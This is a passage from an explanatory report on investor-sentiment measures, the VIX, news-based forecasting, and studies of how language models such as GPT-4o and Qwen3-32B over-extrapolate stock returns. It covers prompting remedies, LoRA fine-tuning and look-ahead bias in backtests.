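Instead of asking investors how they feel, a researcher can look at what they do. The best-known index of this type comes from Baker and Wurgler (2006), in *Investor Sentiment and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*. A summary by Kalra (2007) lists its six ingredients:

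- the closed-end fund discount, which is how far shares in certain investment funds trade below the value of what the funds own
- turnover on the New York Stock Exchange
- the number of companies selling shares to the public for the first time
- the average return on those new shares on their first day
- the proportion of companies' new financing that comes from shares rather than debt
- the dividend premium, which is how much more investors pay for companies that pay dividends than for those that don't

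Baker and Wurgler put the six series on a common scale and combined them into one weighted sum. They used principal component analysis to choose weights that capture as much as possible of what the series have in common. The fund discount and the dividend premium have negative weights because both tend to be high when investors are cautious.

Sentiment is expected to matter most for shares that are hard to value. A profitable utility company with steady dividends has a fairly clear value, but a young company without profits could be worth a lot or nothing, so investors' mood can affect its price more. Betting against such shares is also riskier and more expensive, so it is harder for other traders to correct the price.

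The monthly returns from 1963 to 2001 fit this idea. After periods of low sentiment, returns were relatively high for companies that were small, volatile, unprofitable or distressed, or that paid no dividends. Shares in the smallest tenth of companies then returned about 2.4% a month, compared with about 0.9% for the largest tenth. After high sentiment, these differences shrank or reversed. Like momentum, this is mainly a pattern in relative returns, so a forecaster can't simply apply it to the S&P 500.

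*Who Are the Sentiment Traders?* notes that volatile shares tend to rise in the same month as the Baker-Wurgler measure of changes in sentiment. A forecaster can't use that relation, because prices have already risen by the time the new reading is available.

The original index is a weak predictor of whole-market returns. Its R-squared for monthly returns is 0.30% in-sample and 0.15% out of sample, according to *Investor Sentiment Aligned* (2015), a CFA Institute digest of the paper of the same name by Huang, Jiang and colleagues. Their own index reached 1.70% and 1.23%. In a market without drift, the out-of-sample figures correspond to hit rates of 51.2% for the original index and 53.5% for the new one, by the formula in the first section.

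The six series may move together for reasons unrelated to future returns, and principal component analysis captures this shared noise along with the sentiment. Huang, Jiang and colleagues instead built an index that gave more weight to the part of each series that was related to the market's later return. High values of their index predicted low returns. If the market's monthly volatility is 4.6%, an in-sample R-squared of 1.70% means that a rise of one standard deviation in the index lowers the forecast of next month's return by about 0.6 percentage points.

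Choosing weights by their relation to returns also makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the data, so the out-of-sample figure is more reliable. Even that figure should be treated with caution, because the researchers already knew which sentiment measures had worked in earlier studies, and many published predictors failed in the review by Goyal and colleagues.

The direction of the relation between sentiment and later returns also varies by market. *Can Investor Sentiment Be a Momentum Time-Series Predictor?* (Han and Li, 2015) found that in China high sentiment reliably predicted high market returns in the following month. A language model that had learned from American research to expect low returns after high sentiment would have made the wrong forecast there.

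It's also unclear whether all six ingredients measure sentiment. *Investor Sentiment and the Closed-End Fund Puzzle* (Lee, Shleifer and Thaler, 1990) argued that the fund discount does, because individual investors hold both the funds and small companies' shares, and discounts narrow when those shares do well. But *Investor Sentiment Measures* (Qiu and Welch, 2004) found that the discount correlated poorly with consumer confidence. In the few years with a direct survey of investors, consumer confidence matched the survey well and the discount didn't. So a forecaster who uses the discount to measure investor sentiment can get the opposite reading from one who uses consumer confidence.

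### The VIX as a forecast of volatility and of direction

The VIX is often called a fear gauge, but its calculation uses only option prices. An option on the S&P 500 pays its owner if the index ends up beyond a stated level, the strike price. Options on large moves cost more when traders expect bigger swings. Leaving out interest and a small correction, the formula is

VIX² ≈ (2 ÷ T) × Σ (ΔK ÷ K²) × option price

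where K is the strike price, ΔK is the gap between neighbouring strikes, and T is the time until the options expire, about 30 days, as a fraction of a year. The sum covers options that would pay only if the index rose above, or fell below, its expected level by at least the distance to the strike. The result is a decimal, so 0.16 corresponds to a VIX of 16.

The VIX contains some information about future volatility that a price history lacks. If an election or an important interest-rate decision is two weeks away, traders will pay more for options even if the market has been calm. But the VIX has usually been higher than the volatility that followed, because investors pay extra for protection against crashes, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

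This matters when a model converts the VIX into a probability. With a VIX of 20 and the 7% yearly drift used earlier, a normal distribution gives a 2.7% chance of a fall of more than 10% in the next month. If expected volatility is really 16%, the chance is only 0.8%. Both numbers are probably too low, because real returns have more extreme falls than a normal distribution, but their ratio shows how sensitive such forecasts are to the volatility estimate.

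Whether a high VIX makes a rise more or less likely depends on how much extra return investors demand for the risk. In the first section's example, doubling volatility from 16% to 32% made a rise over the next month slightly less likely, because the expected return stayed at 7% a year. If the expected return doubles along with volatility, the chance of a rise stays at 55%. If the expected return grows in proportion to the variance, as it does in some theories, it reaches 28% a year and the chance of a rise goes up to 60%. A forecaster can't tell from the VIX alone which of these is right.

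The VIX usually jumps when share prices fall, so it overlaps with the recent price history. A model that lowers its forecast once because the market fell and again because the VIX rose may be counting the same fall twice.

The gap between the VIX and actual volatility may predict the market's direction better than the VIX itself. Bollerslev, Tauchen and Zhou (2009), in *Expected Stock Returns and Variance Risk Premia*, subtracted the market's recent variance from the variance implied by options. In data starting in 1990, large gaps tended to precede high market returns, especially over about three months. They interpreted the gap as a measure of how much investors were paying to avoid uncertainty. On this view, fear tends to precede gains, whereas a simple reading of the VIX as a "fear gauge" would suggest losses.

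### Newspapers and Twitter

*Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (Tetlock, 2007) measured mood from a daily market column in the *Wall Street Journal* between 1984 and 1999. A program counted words in categories from a psychology dictionary, and Tetlock combined the categories into one measure of pessimism. When pessimism was one standard deviation higher, the Dow Jones index returned about 0.08 percentage points less the next day, after accounting for recent returns and trading volume. The index recovered most of the loss within the week.

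The rebound suggests that the column reflected a passing mood rather than bad news about companies, which should have lowered prices permanently. A pessimistic column was therefore a reason to expect a slightly worse return the next day and slightly better ones later in the week. Low returns also led to more pessimistic columns, so this measure, too, partly restated past prices.

The effect was small. If the Dow's daily volatility is about 1%, a difference of 0.08 percentage points per standard deviation corresponds to a correlation of 0.08. Ignoring the market's drift, a forecast with that correlation would get the direction right on about 52.6% of days.

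*Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (Bollen, Mao and Zeng, 2011) scored almost ten million tweets from 2008 on six moods, such as calm and happiness. It reported that adding the calm score to past values of the Dow let a neural network predict the index's daily direction with 86.7% accuracy, far higher than any result in the previous section.

The test period, however, was only 15 trading days in December 2008, and 86.7% is 13 correct days. The same network got 11 days right, or 73.3%, using past values of the Dow and no tweets, so adding calm gained just two correct days. This makes 73.3% the right baseline, not 50%. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 73.3% would get at least 13 of 15 days right about 19% of the time, compared with 0.4% for one with a true accuracy of 50%.

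Bollen and colleagues also had several chances to find a good result. They first tested seven mood series at several delays to see which were related to the Dow, then tried eight combinations of inputs in the network. And 2008 was an unusual year, because a financial crisis dominated the news and the market.

Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, re-examined the claim with their own version of the calm measure and didn't find reliable predictive value beyond the original period. Even without the replication, the claimed 87% hit rate on the Dow's daily direction was a reason for doubt, because trading on a real hit rate that high would have made someone extremely rich within a few years.

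### Headlines scored by a language model

Counting words fails when good and bad news use the same vocabulary. For example, a commercial news service gave the headline "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback" a positive score for Humana, one of the two health insurers. GPT-4 labelled it negative, on the grounds that Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover at a high price.

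In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, last revised October 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang gave GPT-4 a company's name and a single headline, but no prices. They told it to act as a financial expert and asked whether the news was good or bad for the share price in the short term. They scored "yes" (good news) as +1, "no" (bad news) as −1 and "unknown" as 0.

The sample has about 159,000 company-headline pairs, covering 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. Two thirds of the headlines came from press releases. The version of GPT-4 used had a training cutoff of September 2021, so its training data shouldn't include what happened after the headlines appeared.

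Most of the headlines appeared while the market was closed. For these, Lopez-Lira and Tang measured the initial reaction (from the previous close to the next open) separately from the drift over the following trading day. On average, shares with good news opened 1.27% higher and those with bad news opened 1.79% lower. A portfolio that bought the first group and sold the second short at the previous close would have made money on 93.3% of days, but nobody could have earned this return by reading the headlines, because prices had already moved when trading started.

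An investor who opened long and short positions at the opening price and closed them at the end of the day would have earned the drift of 0.34% a day before costs. This portfolio made money on 58% of days. The drift added another 0.19% on the second day and was not significant after that. The profits had little to do with general market movements, since the portfolio held both long and short positions.

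About three quarters of the first day's profit came from shares with bad news. The drift was much stronger in small companies. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's regressions, changing the score from bad to good raised the next day's return by about 0.17 percentage points for larger companies, but by almost one percentage point for the smallest size group. After bad news, the largest third of companies showed no drift.

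Some kinds of news left more drift than others. Prices absorbed earnings reports and clinical trial results almost immediately. GPT-4 read these headlines correctly too, but there was nothing left to gain by the time the market opened. Prices reacted more slowly to insider share dealings, dividend announcements and presentations at healthcare conferences.

Trading costs would remove much of the profit. The strategy replaced nearly its whole portfolio every day, with turnover of about 190%. At a cost of 0.1% for buying and selling a position, it would lose 0.19 of its 0.34 percentage points a day. At 0.2%, it would lose 0.38 points, more than it earned. Zhang and Zhang's cost estimates for smaller American companies, given in the previous section, fall in this range. Betting against small companies also requires borrowing their shares, which can be expensive. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that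 only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could profit.

The profits also shrank over time. The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by its volatility, fell as follows (annualized and before costs):

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
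| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The standard errors are estimated as roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years in each period. The drop from 2022 to 2023 could easily be chance, and the last figure isn't clearly above zero. The fall from the first period to the last is about two standard errors, so the decline was probably real. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors had started using language models to read the news, which would make prices adjust faster, but acknowledge that other market changes could have contributed. In an interview for i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said that the simple version had probably already stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets.

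### New information and old mood

The headline study has stronger evidence of prediction than the surveys or the mood indices, mainly because its information was newer. A headline can contain a fact that wasn't public an hour earlier. For a day or two, some investors haven't read it or worked out what it means, and a forecaster who has can be ahead of them. The weekly AAII figure is public too, but it summarizes opinions people already hold, often formed in response to price changes. A headline loses its advantage after a few days, so a user who pastes last week's news into a prompt is giving the model information that the price history probably already reflects.

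Even when news is fresh, a model can be very good at recognizing the tone that other investors recognize and still add nothing to what the price already reflects. Lopez-Lira and Tang also tested FinBERT, a smaller model trained on financial text. Its portfolio got the direction of the initial reaction right on 90% of days but lost money on the drift that followed. The comparison with GPT-4 is imperfect because FinBERT labelled three quarters of the headlines neutral.

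It's harder to get an advantage from news about the whole market. Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which a wealth management firm showed people the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page and let them bet on the S&P 500. The participants often misjudged how the market would react to the news. Their bets were right 51.5% of the time, about 45% of participants lost money, and 16% lost everything they had been given to bet with.

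The same news can be good or bad depending on circumstances. Strong employment figures suggest healthy company profits, but when inflation is high they can also make a rise in interest rates more likely. Zhang and Zhang also point out that news about trades by Cathie Wood, a well-known fund manager, seemed to coincide with gains in growth shares before 2022 and with weaker results or losses in the following two years. A model that labels text as positive or negative without accounting for what investors expected or what the central bank might do will miss such reversals.

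Some evidence suggests that market-wide news helps over longer horizons. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* used ChatGPT to identify good news and found that such news predicted the market's return in the following month, including out of sample. An investor who followed the forecasts would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the market. Unlike the headline study, this test covered years within ChatGPT's training period. The paper argues that the model was only interpreting language, whose meaning changes little over time, but the model could still have recognized some of the events.

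More text doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. In *The Wall Street Neophyte* (2023), ChatGPT used tweets and past prices to predict whether individual shares would rise or fall. It struggled to beat logistic regression, a much simpler, standard statistical method. Asking it to explain its predictions step by step didn't reliably help.

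## How language models turn a price history into a forecast

A list of returns doesn't contain the new facts or recognizable tone that a headline can, so a forecast made from returns alone depends on how much weight the language model gives to each one. Researchers can estimate these weights by giving the model many price histories and measuring how its forecasts change, but they can't read them directly from the model's billions of parameters.

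Chen and colleagues did this in the GPT-4o experiments described in the first section. They posted the first version of their study in September 2024, so most of it concerns a model that is now old. The December 2025 version includes some tests of three other models.

### Ranking ten shares

The human forecasts came from Forcerank, a website where people competed to rank ten shares by their returns over the following week. Chen and colleagues used 1,283 contests from February 2016 to December 2017, covering 200 shares and averaging about 12 people each. GPT-4o ranked the same shares from their past returns alone, while the people knew which companies they were ranking and could look up anything they liked.

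To estimate the weights, Chen and colleagues used a linear regression:

Y(i, t+1) = γ + β₀ × R(i, t) + β₁ × R(i, t−1) + … + β₁₁ × R(i, t−11) + ε(i, t)

Here i is the share and t is the latest week before the forecast. Y is the share's forecast rank for the following week, from 1 for the lowest expected return to 10 for the highest. R(i, t) is the share's return in the latest week, R(i, t−1) is its return the week before, and so on. Each β is the weight on one week's return, holding the other eleven constant. γ is the intercept, and ε is the part of the rank that past returns don't explain.

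The regression was run on the people's average ranks, on GPT-4o's ranks, and on the returns that followed. The table gives the weights for the most recent seven weeks.

| Return from | People's ranks | GPT-4o's ranks | Actual return in the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest week | 12.62 | 38.84 | 1.15 (not significant) |
| 1 week earlier | 2.31 | 2.94 | −3.06 |
| 2 weeks earlier | 2.18 | 1.92 | −3.90 |
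| 3 weeks earlier | 2.58 | 0.87 (not significant) | −2.80 |
| 4 weeks earlier | 2.25 | 1.15 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| 5 weeks earlier | 2.32 | 2.08 | 3.07 |
| 6 weeks earlier | 1.53 | −0.38 (not significant) | 5.32 |
| Variation explained by all 12 weeks | 4.3% | 35.3% | 1.1% |

An extra percentage point of return in the latest week raised a share by about 0.39 places in GPT-4o's ranking and 0.13 places in the people's. An extra point in the week before raised it by only 0.03 places in GPT-4o's ranking. The last column is in different units, so only its signs are comparable with the others. The latest week's return had no clear relation to the next week's return, while returns in the three weeks before it had a negative one, consistent with short-term reversal. Both the people and GPT-4o over-extrapolated, meaning they expected past returns to continue more strongly than later returns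 justified.

When Chen and colleagues replaced all the returns with ranks within each contest, a share that stood one place higher in last week's ranking stood, on average, 0.91 places higher in GPT-4o's forecast. The figure was 0.30 for people's forecasts and −0.02 for actual performance, which is not clearly different from zero. Past ranks explained 84% of the variation in GPT-4o's ranks, so GPT-4o mostly sorted the shares by last week's return.

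Such a sort was close to useless in these two years. GPT-4o's rankings were weakly and negatively related to the returns that followed. Each extra place in the ranking went with a daily return 0.0012 percentage points lower over the next week, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero. The relation was stronger for the part of the ranking that past returns explained, once Chen and colleagues also accounted for company characteristics, but only borderline significant. A version with 24 weeks of returns gave clearer negative results. So the latest week's return mostly added noise to the rankings, and there is only moderate evidence that it made them worse than random.

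Chen and colleagues also summarized the weights in a single measure of extrapolation. They assumed that

Y = 5.5 + λ₁ × (weighted average of past returns)

where 5.5 is the middle rank, λ₁ is the overall strength of the reaction, and each week's weight is λ₂ times the weight of the week after it. The measure is λ₁ × (1 − λ₂), which is high when a forecaster reacts strongly and mainly to recent returns. It came to 38.03 for GPT-4o and 12.19 for people. GPT-4o's λ₂ was only 0.07, so the latest week got about 93% of the weight, compared with about 72% for people, whose λ₂ was 0.28.

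GPT-4o had only past returns to go on, whereas the people could base their rankings on news or on opinions about the companies, so the comparison does not show that GPT-4o was three times as biased. A forecaster ranking ten shares also has to give each one a different place, even if it expects them all to do about equally well. A large weight therefore shows which information GPT-4o used to separate the shares, but not how far apart it expected their returns to be.

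When Chen and colleagues added company data such as market value, earnings and debt to the prompt, the weight on the latest week fell only slightly, from 38.8 to between 36 and 37.5. GPT-4o's average stated confidence in its rankings was 0.73, which is hard to justify when the rankings showed no visible skill.

The weights don't seem to come from the model having memorized these particular weeks. In new contests that Chen and colleagues built from real shares, the weight on the latest week was 23.3 for 2023 and 25.6 for months in 2024 after the model's training data ended.

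### Charts, cash flows and the S&P 500

When GPT-4o was given candlestick charts instead of numbers, it still ranked recent winners higher, but the pattern was much weaker. The latest week had a weight of 6.3 and the week before it 5.0, and weekly returns explained just 2.4% of the variation in the ranks. Chen and colleagues note that weekly returns are hard to calculate from daily candles. GPT-4o may also have been responding to the overall slope of each chart, which would explain the more even weights, since a chart that starts at $100 makes the total gain over twelve weeks easy to see.

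The label on the numbers made almost no difference. When Chen and colleagues described the same figures to GPT-4o as quarterly changes in companies' cash flows, the weight on the latest figure was 39.5. GPT-4o seems to have treated the figures as a generic sequence of numbers.

GPT-4o answered the AAII survey's question about the stock market's next six months for 438 months from 1987 to 2024, each time given the previous twelve monthly S&P 500 returns. Its answers were scored as 1 for "up", 0 for "no change" and −1 for "down". The latest month's return had a weight of 9.17, compared with 1.42 in the survey itself, and the weights mostly shrank for earlier months. None of the twelve monthly returns was significantly related to the market's actual return over the next six months.

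Those two weights exaggerate the difference, because the survey averages many people's answers and so moves less than a single forecaster's score. After a month with a return 4.4 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), GPT-4o's score rose by 0.56 of its standard deviation, and the survey rose by about 0.35 of its own. On this comparison, GPT-4o reacted about 1.6 times as strongly as the association's members.

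Three other models gave similar results on the S&P 500 question. The weight on the latest month was 8.9 for OpenAI's o1-preview, 10.6 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.0 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Working through the problem at length before answering, as o1-preview does, barely changed the weight.

### Series with a known pattern

The pattern in real returns is unknown, so it's difficult to say exactly how a good forecaster should have weighted them. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating the data, as Chen and colleagues did for monthly market returns with seven levels of autocorrelation between −0.9 and 0.9. A high return is usually followed by a low one at −0.9 and by another high one at 0.9.

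At 0.9, a good forecaster would raise the forecast for the next six months by about 4.2 points in total for each extra point of return in the latest month. At −0.9, a good forecaster would lower it by about 0.2 points. GPT-4o gave the latest month about the same weight at all seven levels, between 5.9 and 6.8. The weight was 6.6 at 0.9 and 5.9 at −0.9.

Other researchers have borrowed an experiment from Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), who tested about 207 people in *Overreaction in Expectations*. It uses a series called AR(1), in which each value depends on the one before:

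x(t) = ρ × x(t−1) + ε(t)

The persistence ρ is between 0 and 1, and ε is a random shock with a standard deviation of 20. The best forecast of the next value is ρ times the latest one. This forecast is always zero if ρ is 0, because past values contain no information about the next one, and it equals the latest value if ρ is 1, because the series is then a random walk. Participants see 40 values, forecast the next two, then see the next value and forecast again.

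Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran this experiment on Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download and modify. Because each value gets two forecasts, one made two steps ahead and one made a step later, they could measure how the model revised its forecast when a new value arrived. They then estimated

actual value − latest forecast = a + b × (latest forecast − earlier forecast)

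The coefficient b is zero when the model revises its forecasts by the right amount and negative when it revises them too far. For Qwen3-32B, b ranged from −0.46 when ρ, the persistence of the series, was 0 to −0.26 when ρ was 1. A b of −0.46 means that when the model raised its forecast by 10, the actual value was on average 4.6 below the new forecast. People in the original experiment also overreacted most to the least persistent series.

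The test has two weaknesses. Random errors in the forecasts also make b negative, since a forecast that is too high by chance looks like an excessive upward revision. And Gao and colleagues asked the model to predict the change from the latest value, which may have encouraged it to treat that value as a starting point. But the forecasts were clearly poor. When ρ was 0, the model should have forecast zero every time, but its forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as that of the series.

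In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) showed six models charts of AR(1) series and estimated the persistence (ρ) implied by each model's forecasts. For forecasts one step ahead, the estimates were close to the true values for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but too high for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as smaller models. For forecasts five steps ahead, the estimates were too high even for the three larger models, especially when the series had little persistence.

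This conflicts less with the results of Chen and colleagues than it first appears. GPT-4o over-extrapolated in both studies. The S&P 500 question calls for a six-month forecast based on monthly returns, so it resembles the five-step task, which the larger models also got wrong. Neither study tested whether larger models are better at ranking shares for the following week.

### Optimism and narrow ranges

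A model's forecasts can also be too high or too certain. Chen and colleagues randomly chose 500 cases, each a share in a particular month between 1926 and 2023, and gave GPT-4o five to ten years of monthly returns for each. They asked the model for the next month's expected return, a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The model gave a usable answer in 485 cases.

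| | GPT-4o's forecast | Past returns in the prompt | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 2.00% | 1.38% | 1.12% |
| Low figure (10th percentile) | −10.8% | −10.7% | |
| High figure (90th percentile) | 10.3% | 14.1% | |
| Outcomes between GPT-4o's figures | | | 69.3% |
| Outcomes between the past percentiles | | | 78.0% |

The average forecast was clearly higher than the average of the returns in the prompt. It exceeded the actual returns by more, 0.88 points, but monthly returns vary so much that this gap could have been chance in such a small sample. In an earlier run with 10,000 prompts, the difference was highly significant. Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative. When Chen and colleagues asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the mean answer was 4.11%, which would turn $1 into about $126. The average past return would turn it into about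 $5.

The range between GPT-4o's low and high figures should have contained 80% of outcomes, but it contained only 69%. Copying the 10th and 90th percentiles from the data in the prompt would have worked better. Most of the error was at the high end, where 19% of returns exceeded the high figure, about twice the intended 10%. Individual shares occasionally make very large gains, so their returns stretch further above the average than below it. GPT-4o's ranges instead stretched further below its average forecast of 2% than above it. It still did much better than the finance chiefs in *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013), whose 80% ranges for the market contained only 36% of actual returns.

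GPT-4o's optimism depended heavily on the format of the data. Its forecasts were above the historical average when it was shown a bar chart of past returns, but below it when it was shown a line chart of prices for the same shares. The difference was about 1.8 percentage points a month, more than the average return. In an earlier experiment by Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2019), people were instead more optimistic when they saw price charts than when they saw return charts.

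Not every model is optimistic on average. In a test by Gao and colleagues on large American companies, Qwen3-32B's forecasts averaged 1.1% a month, the same as the actual returns.

### Asking for better forecasts

The cheapest remedy is to change the prompt. Chen and colleagues tried four additions to the S&P 500 question.

| Addition to the prompt | Weight on the latest month |
|---|---|
| None | 9.17 |
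| Think step by step | 9.06 |
| Analyze the data and consider an appropriate model | 7.61 |
| Consider human biases and avoid them | 9.65 |
| A summary of Greenwood and Shleifer's findings on investor surveys | 6.21 |

In the last version, the model was told that investors often expect trends to continue, that such expectations predict returns poorly, and that it should consider whether the recent pattern was likely to reverse. This reduced the weight by about a third, but the weights on all twelve months stayed positive. Similar additions barely improved the forecasts for single shares. The average forecast remained 0.6 to 0.9 points above the historical average, and the ranges still contained only 70% to 72% of outcomes.

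GPT-4o had the relevant knowledge. When Chen and colleagues asked it what mistakes investors make with past returns, its list included extrapolation, and it could also summarize the research on short-term reversals. But none of the prompts specified what weights to use. With only a general warning, the model has to infer the right amount of correction from twelve numbers that contain almost no information about it. The question's wording ("Do you feel...") may also have contributed, since it came from a survey of investors and could have prompted an answer like theirs.

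With Qwen3-32B, a specific warning also worked better than general advice. When Gao and colleagues told the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor, the weight it put on the latest month's return rose slightly, from 0.394 to 0.430. When they defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it, the weight fell to 0.234. Bini and colleagues got the opposite result on a different set of questions. A short instruction to think like a rational investor was the only addition that helped, and it raised the share of rational answers to questions about beliefs by just 3.3 percentage points, averaged over twelve models.

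More detailed additions either didn't help or made results worse. On three questions about risky choices, Bini and colleagues found no benefit from spelling out the steps of a rational decision. When they added a summary of the classic research on human mistakes and told the models to avoid those mistakes, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points. Telling models the form of the equation behind an AR(1) series also made the larger models' one-step forecasts worse.

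### Retraining the model

According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Clifton Green, a researcher on the GPT-4o study, concluded in a January 2026 talk that an effective remedy would have to change the model itself, for instance through fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). Gao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B.

They used a method called LoRA, which leaves the model's original numbers alone and trains a small addition to them. A language model processes each piece of text by multiplying it by large grids of numbers. For an original grid W and an input x, LoRA changes the output from Wx to

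Wx + BAx

where A and B are much smaller grids. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With A at 8 by 5,000 and B at 5,000 by 8, the addition has only 80,000. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts A and B until the forecasts move closer to the examples. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

For the AR(1) series, Gao and colleagues trained the model on about 30,000 examples with the mathematically best forecast as the answer. After this training, b on new series was between −0.07 and 0, and no longer significantly different from zero.

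Nobody knows the best forecast for a real share, so the study used the actual return in the following month as the training target. It trained the model on companies in the S&P 500 from 2001 to 2011, used data from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested on 2016 to 2024. The model's input was twelve monthly returns, without company names or dates. The weight its forecasts placed on the latest month's return was 0.394 before fine-tuning and −0.120 afterwards.

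Two made-up shares both returned +2, −1, +3, 0, +1, −2, +4, +1, −3, +2 and +1 percent over eleven months. In the twelfth month, the first lost 4 percent and the second gained 6 percent. Everything else is equal, so the estimated weights give the average difference between the two forecasts.

| Forecaster | Next month's return for the second share, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3.9 points higher |
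| Original model, told to be a rational investor | 4.3 points higher |
| Original model, warned about extrapolation | 2.3 points higher |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.2 points lower |
| Actual pattern from 2016 to 2024 | 0.5 points lower |

The fine-tuned model is much closer to the actual pattern than the original model, but it now predicts too much reversal. Ignoring the last month and giving both shares the same forecast would have been slightly closer. The actual pattern is uncertain, with a plausible range from about 1 point lower to no difference.

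Gao and colleagues also measured the forecasts' accuracy, which the sign of the weight doesn't show, by comparing them with actual returns. When the original model forecast a return one point higher, the actual return was 0.07 points lower on average. After fine-tuning, it was 0.14 points higher, a statistically significant improvement. This figure would be 1 for well-scaled forecasts, so the differences between the fine-tuned forecasts were about seven times too large. The forecasts explained about 0.1% of the variation in returns, after adjusting for average differences between companies and between months. That corresponds to a hit rate of about 51% by the formula in the first section.

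Fine-tuning also made the model too optimistic. Its average forecast rose from 1.1% to 2.9% a month, while actual returns averaged 1.1%. Gao and colleagues don't report the size of the forecast errors, but their averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate:

mean squared error ≈ (average forecast − average return)² + variance of returns + variance of forecasts × (1 − 2 × slope)

The slope is −0.07 or 0.14, from the previous comparison. Gao and colleagues estimated it after adjusting for company and month, and the calculation assumes it would be the same without that adjustment.

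| Forecast | Average | Standard deviation | Estimated mean squared error | Estimated R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.1% | 4.5 points | 102 | −0.29 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2.9% | 2.2 points | 86 | −0.09 |
| Always 1.1% | 1.1% | 0 | 79 | 0 |

On this estimate, fine-tuning reduced the squared error by about 16%, mainly because the forecasts varied less. But always forecasting the average return would have been more accurate than either version of the model. A different assumption about the slope is unlikely to change this, because the fine-tuned model would need a slope above 0.8 to match that accuracy. The 1.1% average benefits from hindsight, but a forecaster who had guessed 0.6% or 1.6% would have done almost as well.

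Even a successful correction might not last, because the model learned its reversal pattern from returns up to 2011 and such patterns can fade. The August 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* found no established evidence that language models extend number sequences more accurately than specialized forecasting programs. Someone who wants a forecast from returns alone can estimate the weights with an ordinary regression, which takes less computation and is easier to check.

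### Why models extrapolate

Chen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both suggest that language models extrapolate trends because their training text includes market commentary, analyst reports and investment forums, where people often write as if trends will continue. Gao and colleagues add that a later stage of training, in which people rate the model's answers, could reinforce this tendency if the raters also expect trends to continue.

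This is plausible, and GPT-4o's explanations resemble such commentary. When asked to justify its S&P 500 forecasts, it mostly pointed to recent positive returns and upward momentum. But a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it produced the answer, and neither study tested the cause directly. To do that, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes financial text, then compare their forecasts. The success of fine-tuning doesn't show what caused the behaviour, because further training can change a behaviour whatever its cause.

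Several results suggest that financial text is at most part of the explanation. Qwen3-32B overreacted to AR(1) series that had nothing to do with shares, and the weights GPT-4o gave to past values hardly changed when the returns became cash flows. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested models on experiments from operations management, the study of how companies handle work such as inventory and orders. The models overreacted to the newest value in a stable series, where the best forecast gave it no extra weight, and reacted too little to it in an unstable series, where it deserved almost all the weight. People made both mistakes too.

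A more general explanation is that models learn from all kinds of number sequences to rely on the latest value by default. This is often sensible, because populations, temperatures and share prices usually stay close to their latest value. It fails for returns, because last month's return is a very weak predictor of the next one. No experiment has tested this explanation in isolation either, but it fits the finding that GPT-4o used nearly the same weights for zigzagging and smooth series.

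Models don't always make the same detailed mistakes as investors, which suggests they aren't simply copying them. People on Forcerank reacted much more strongly to losses than to gains, with a weight of 16.7 on the latest week's losses and 9.5 on its gains. GPT-4o reacted slightly more to gains, with weights of 41.1 for gains and 36.1 for losses. Its response to price charts was also the opposite of people's.

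The cause of over-extrapolation matters for predicting how newer models will behave. Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models answered questions about beliefs more rationally, which suggests that over-extrapolation could shrink as models improve. On the S&P 500 question, however, the newest model that Chen and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, put more weight on the latest month than the three older ones did. None of these studies estimated how much weight a model released in 2026 puts on each past month. Guo and colleagues did test GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3, which all predicted gains too often, but a model can be too optimistic without extrapolating.

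## Forecasts that use information from the future

Many of the experiments so far were backtests, in which a model makes forecasts for dates that have already passed and researchers compare its answers with what happened. Suppose a researcher gives a model twelve monthly S&P 500 returns up to February 2020 and asks about March. The prompt contains nothing from after February, but the model's training text may include thousands of articles about the crash that March. If the model answers "down", it may just be repeating what it has read. Researchers call it look-ahead when a test on past data uses information that did not exist at the forecast date.

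Returns are so hard to predict that even a faint memory would look like great skill. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, describe a contaminated forecast as

forecast = expected return + γ × M × surprise

The expected return is the best forecast anyone could have made at the time, and the surprise is the difference between the actual return and that forecast. M is the share of the outcome the model has memorized, and γ is the share of that memory that gets into the forecast. Both range from 0 to 1. The forecast's error is (1 − γM) × surprise. If half a percent of each surprise leaks into the forecast (γM = 0.005), the squared error falls by 1%, the same gain as from an R-squared of 1%, which is respectable for monthly returns. If γM is 0.1, the squared error falls by 19%.

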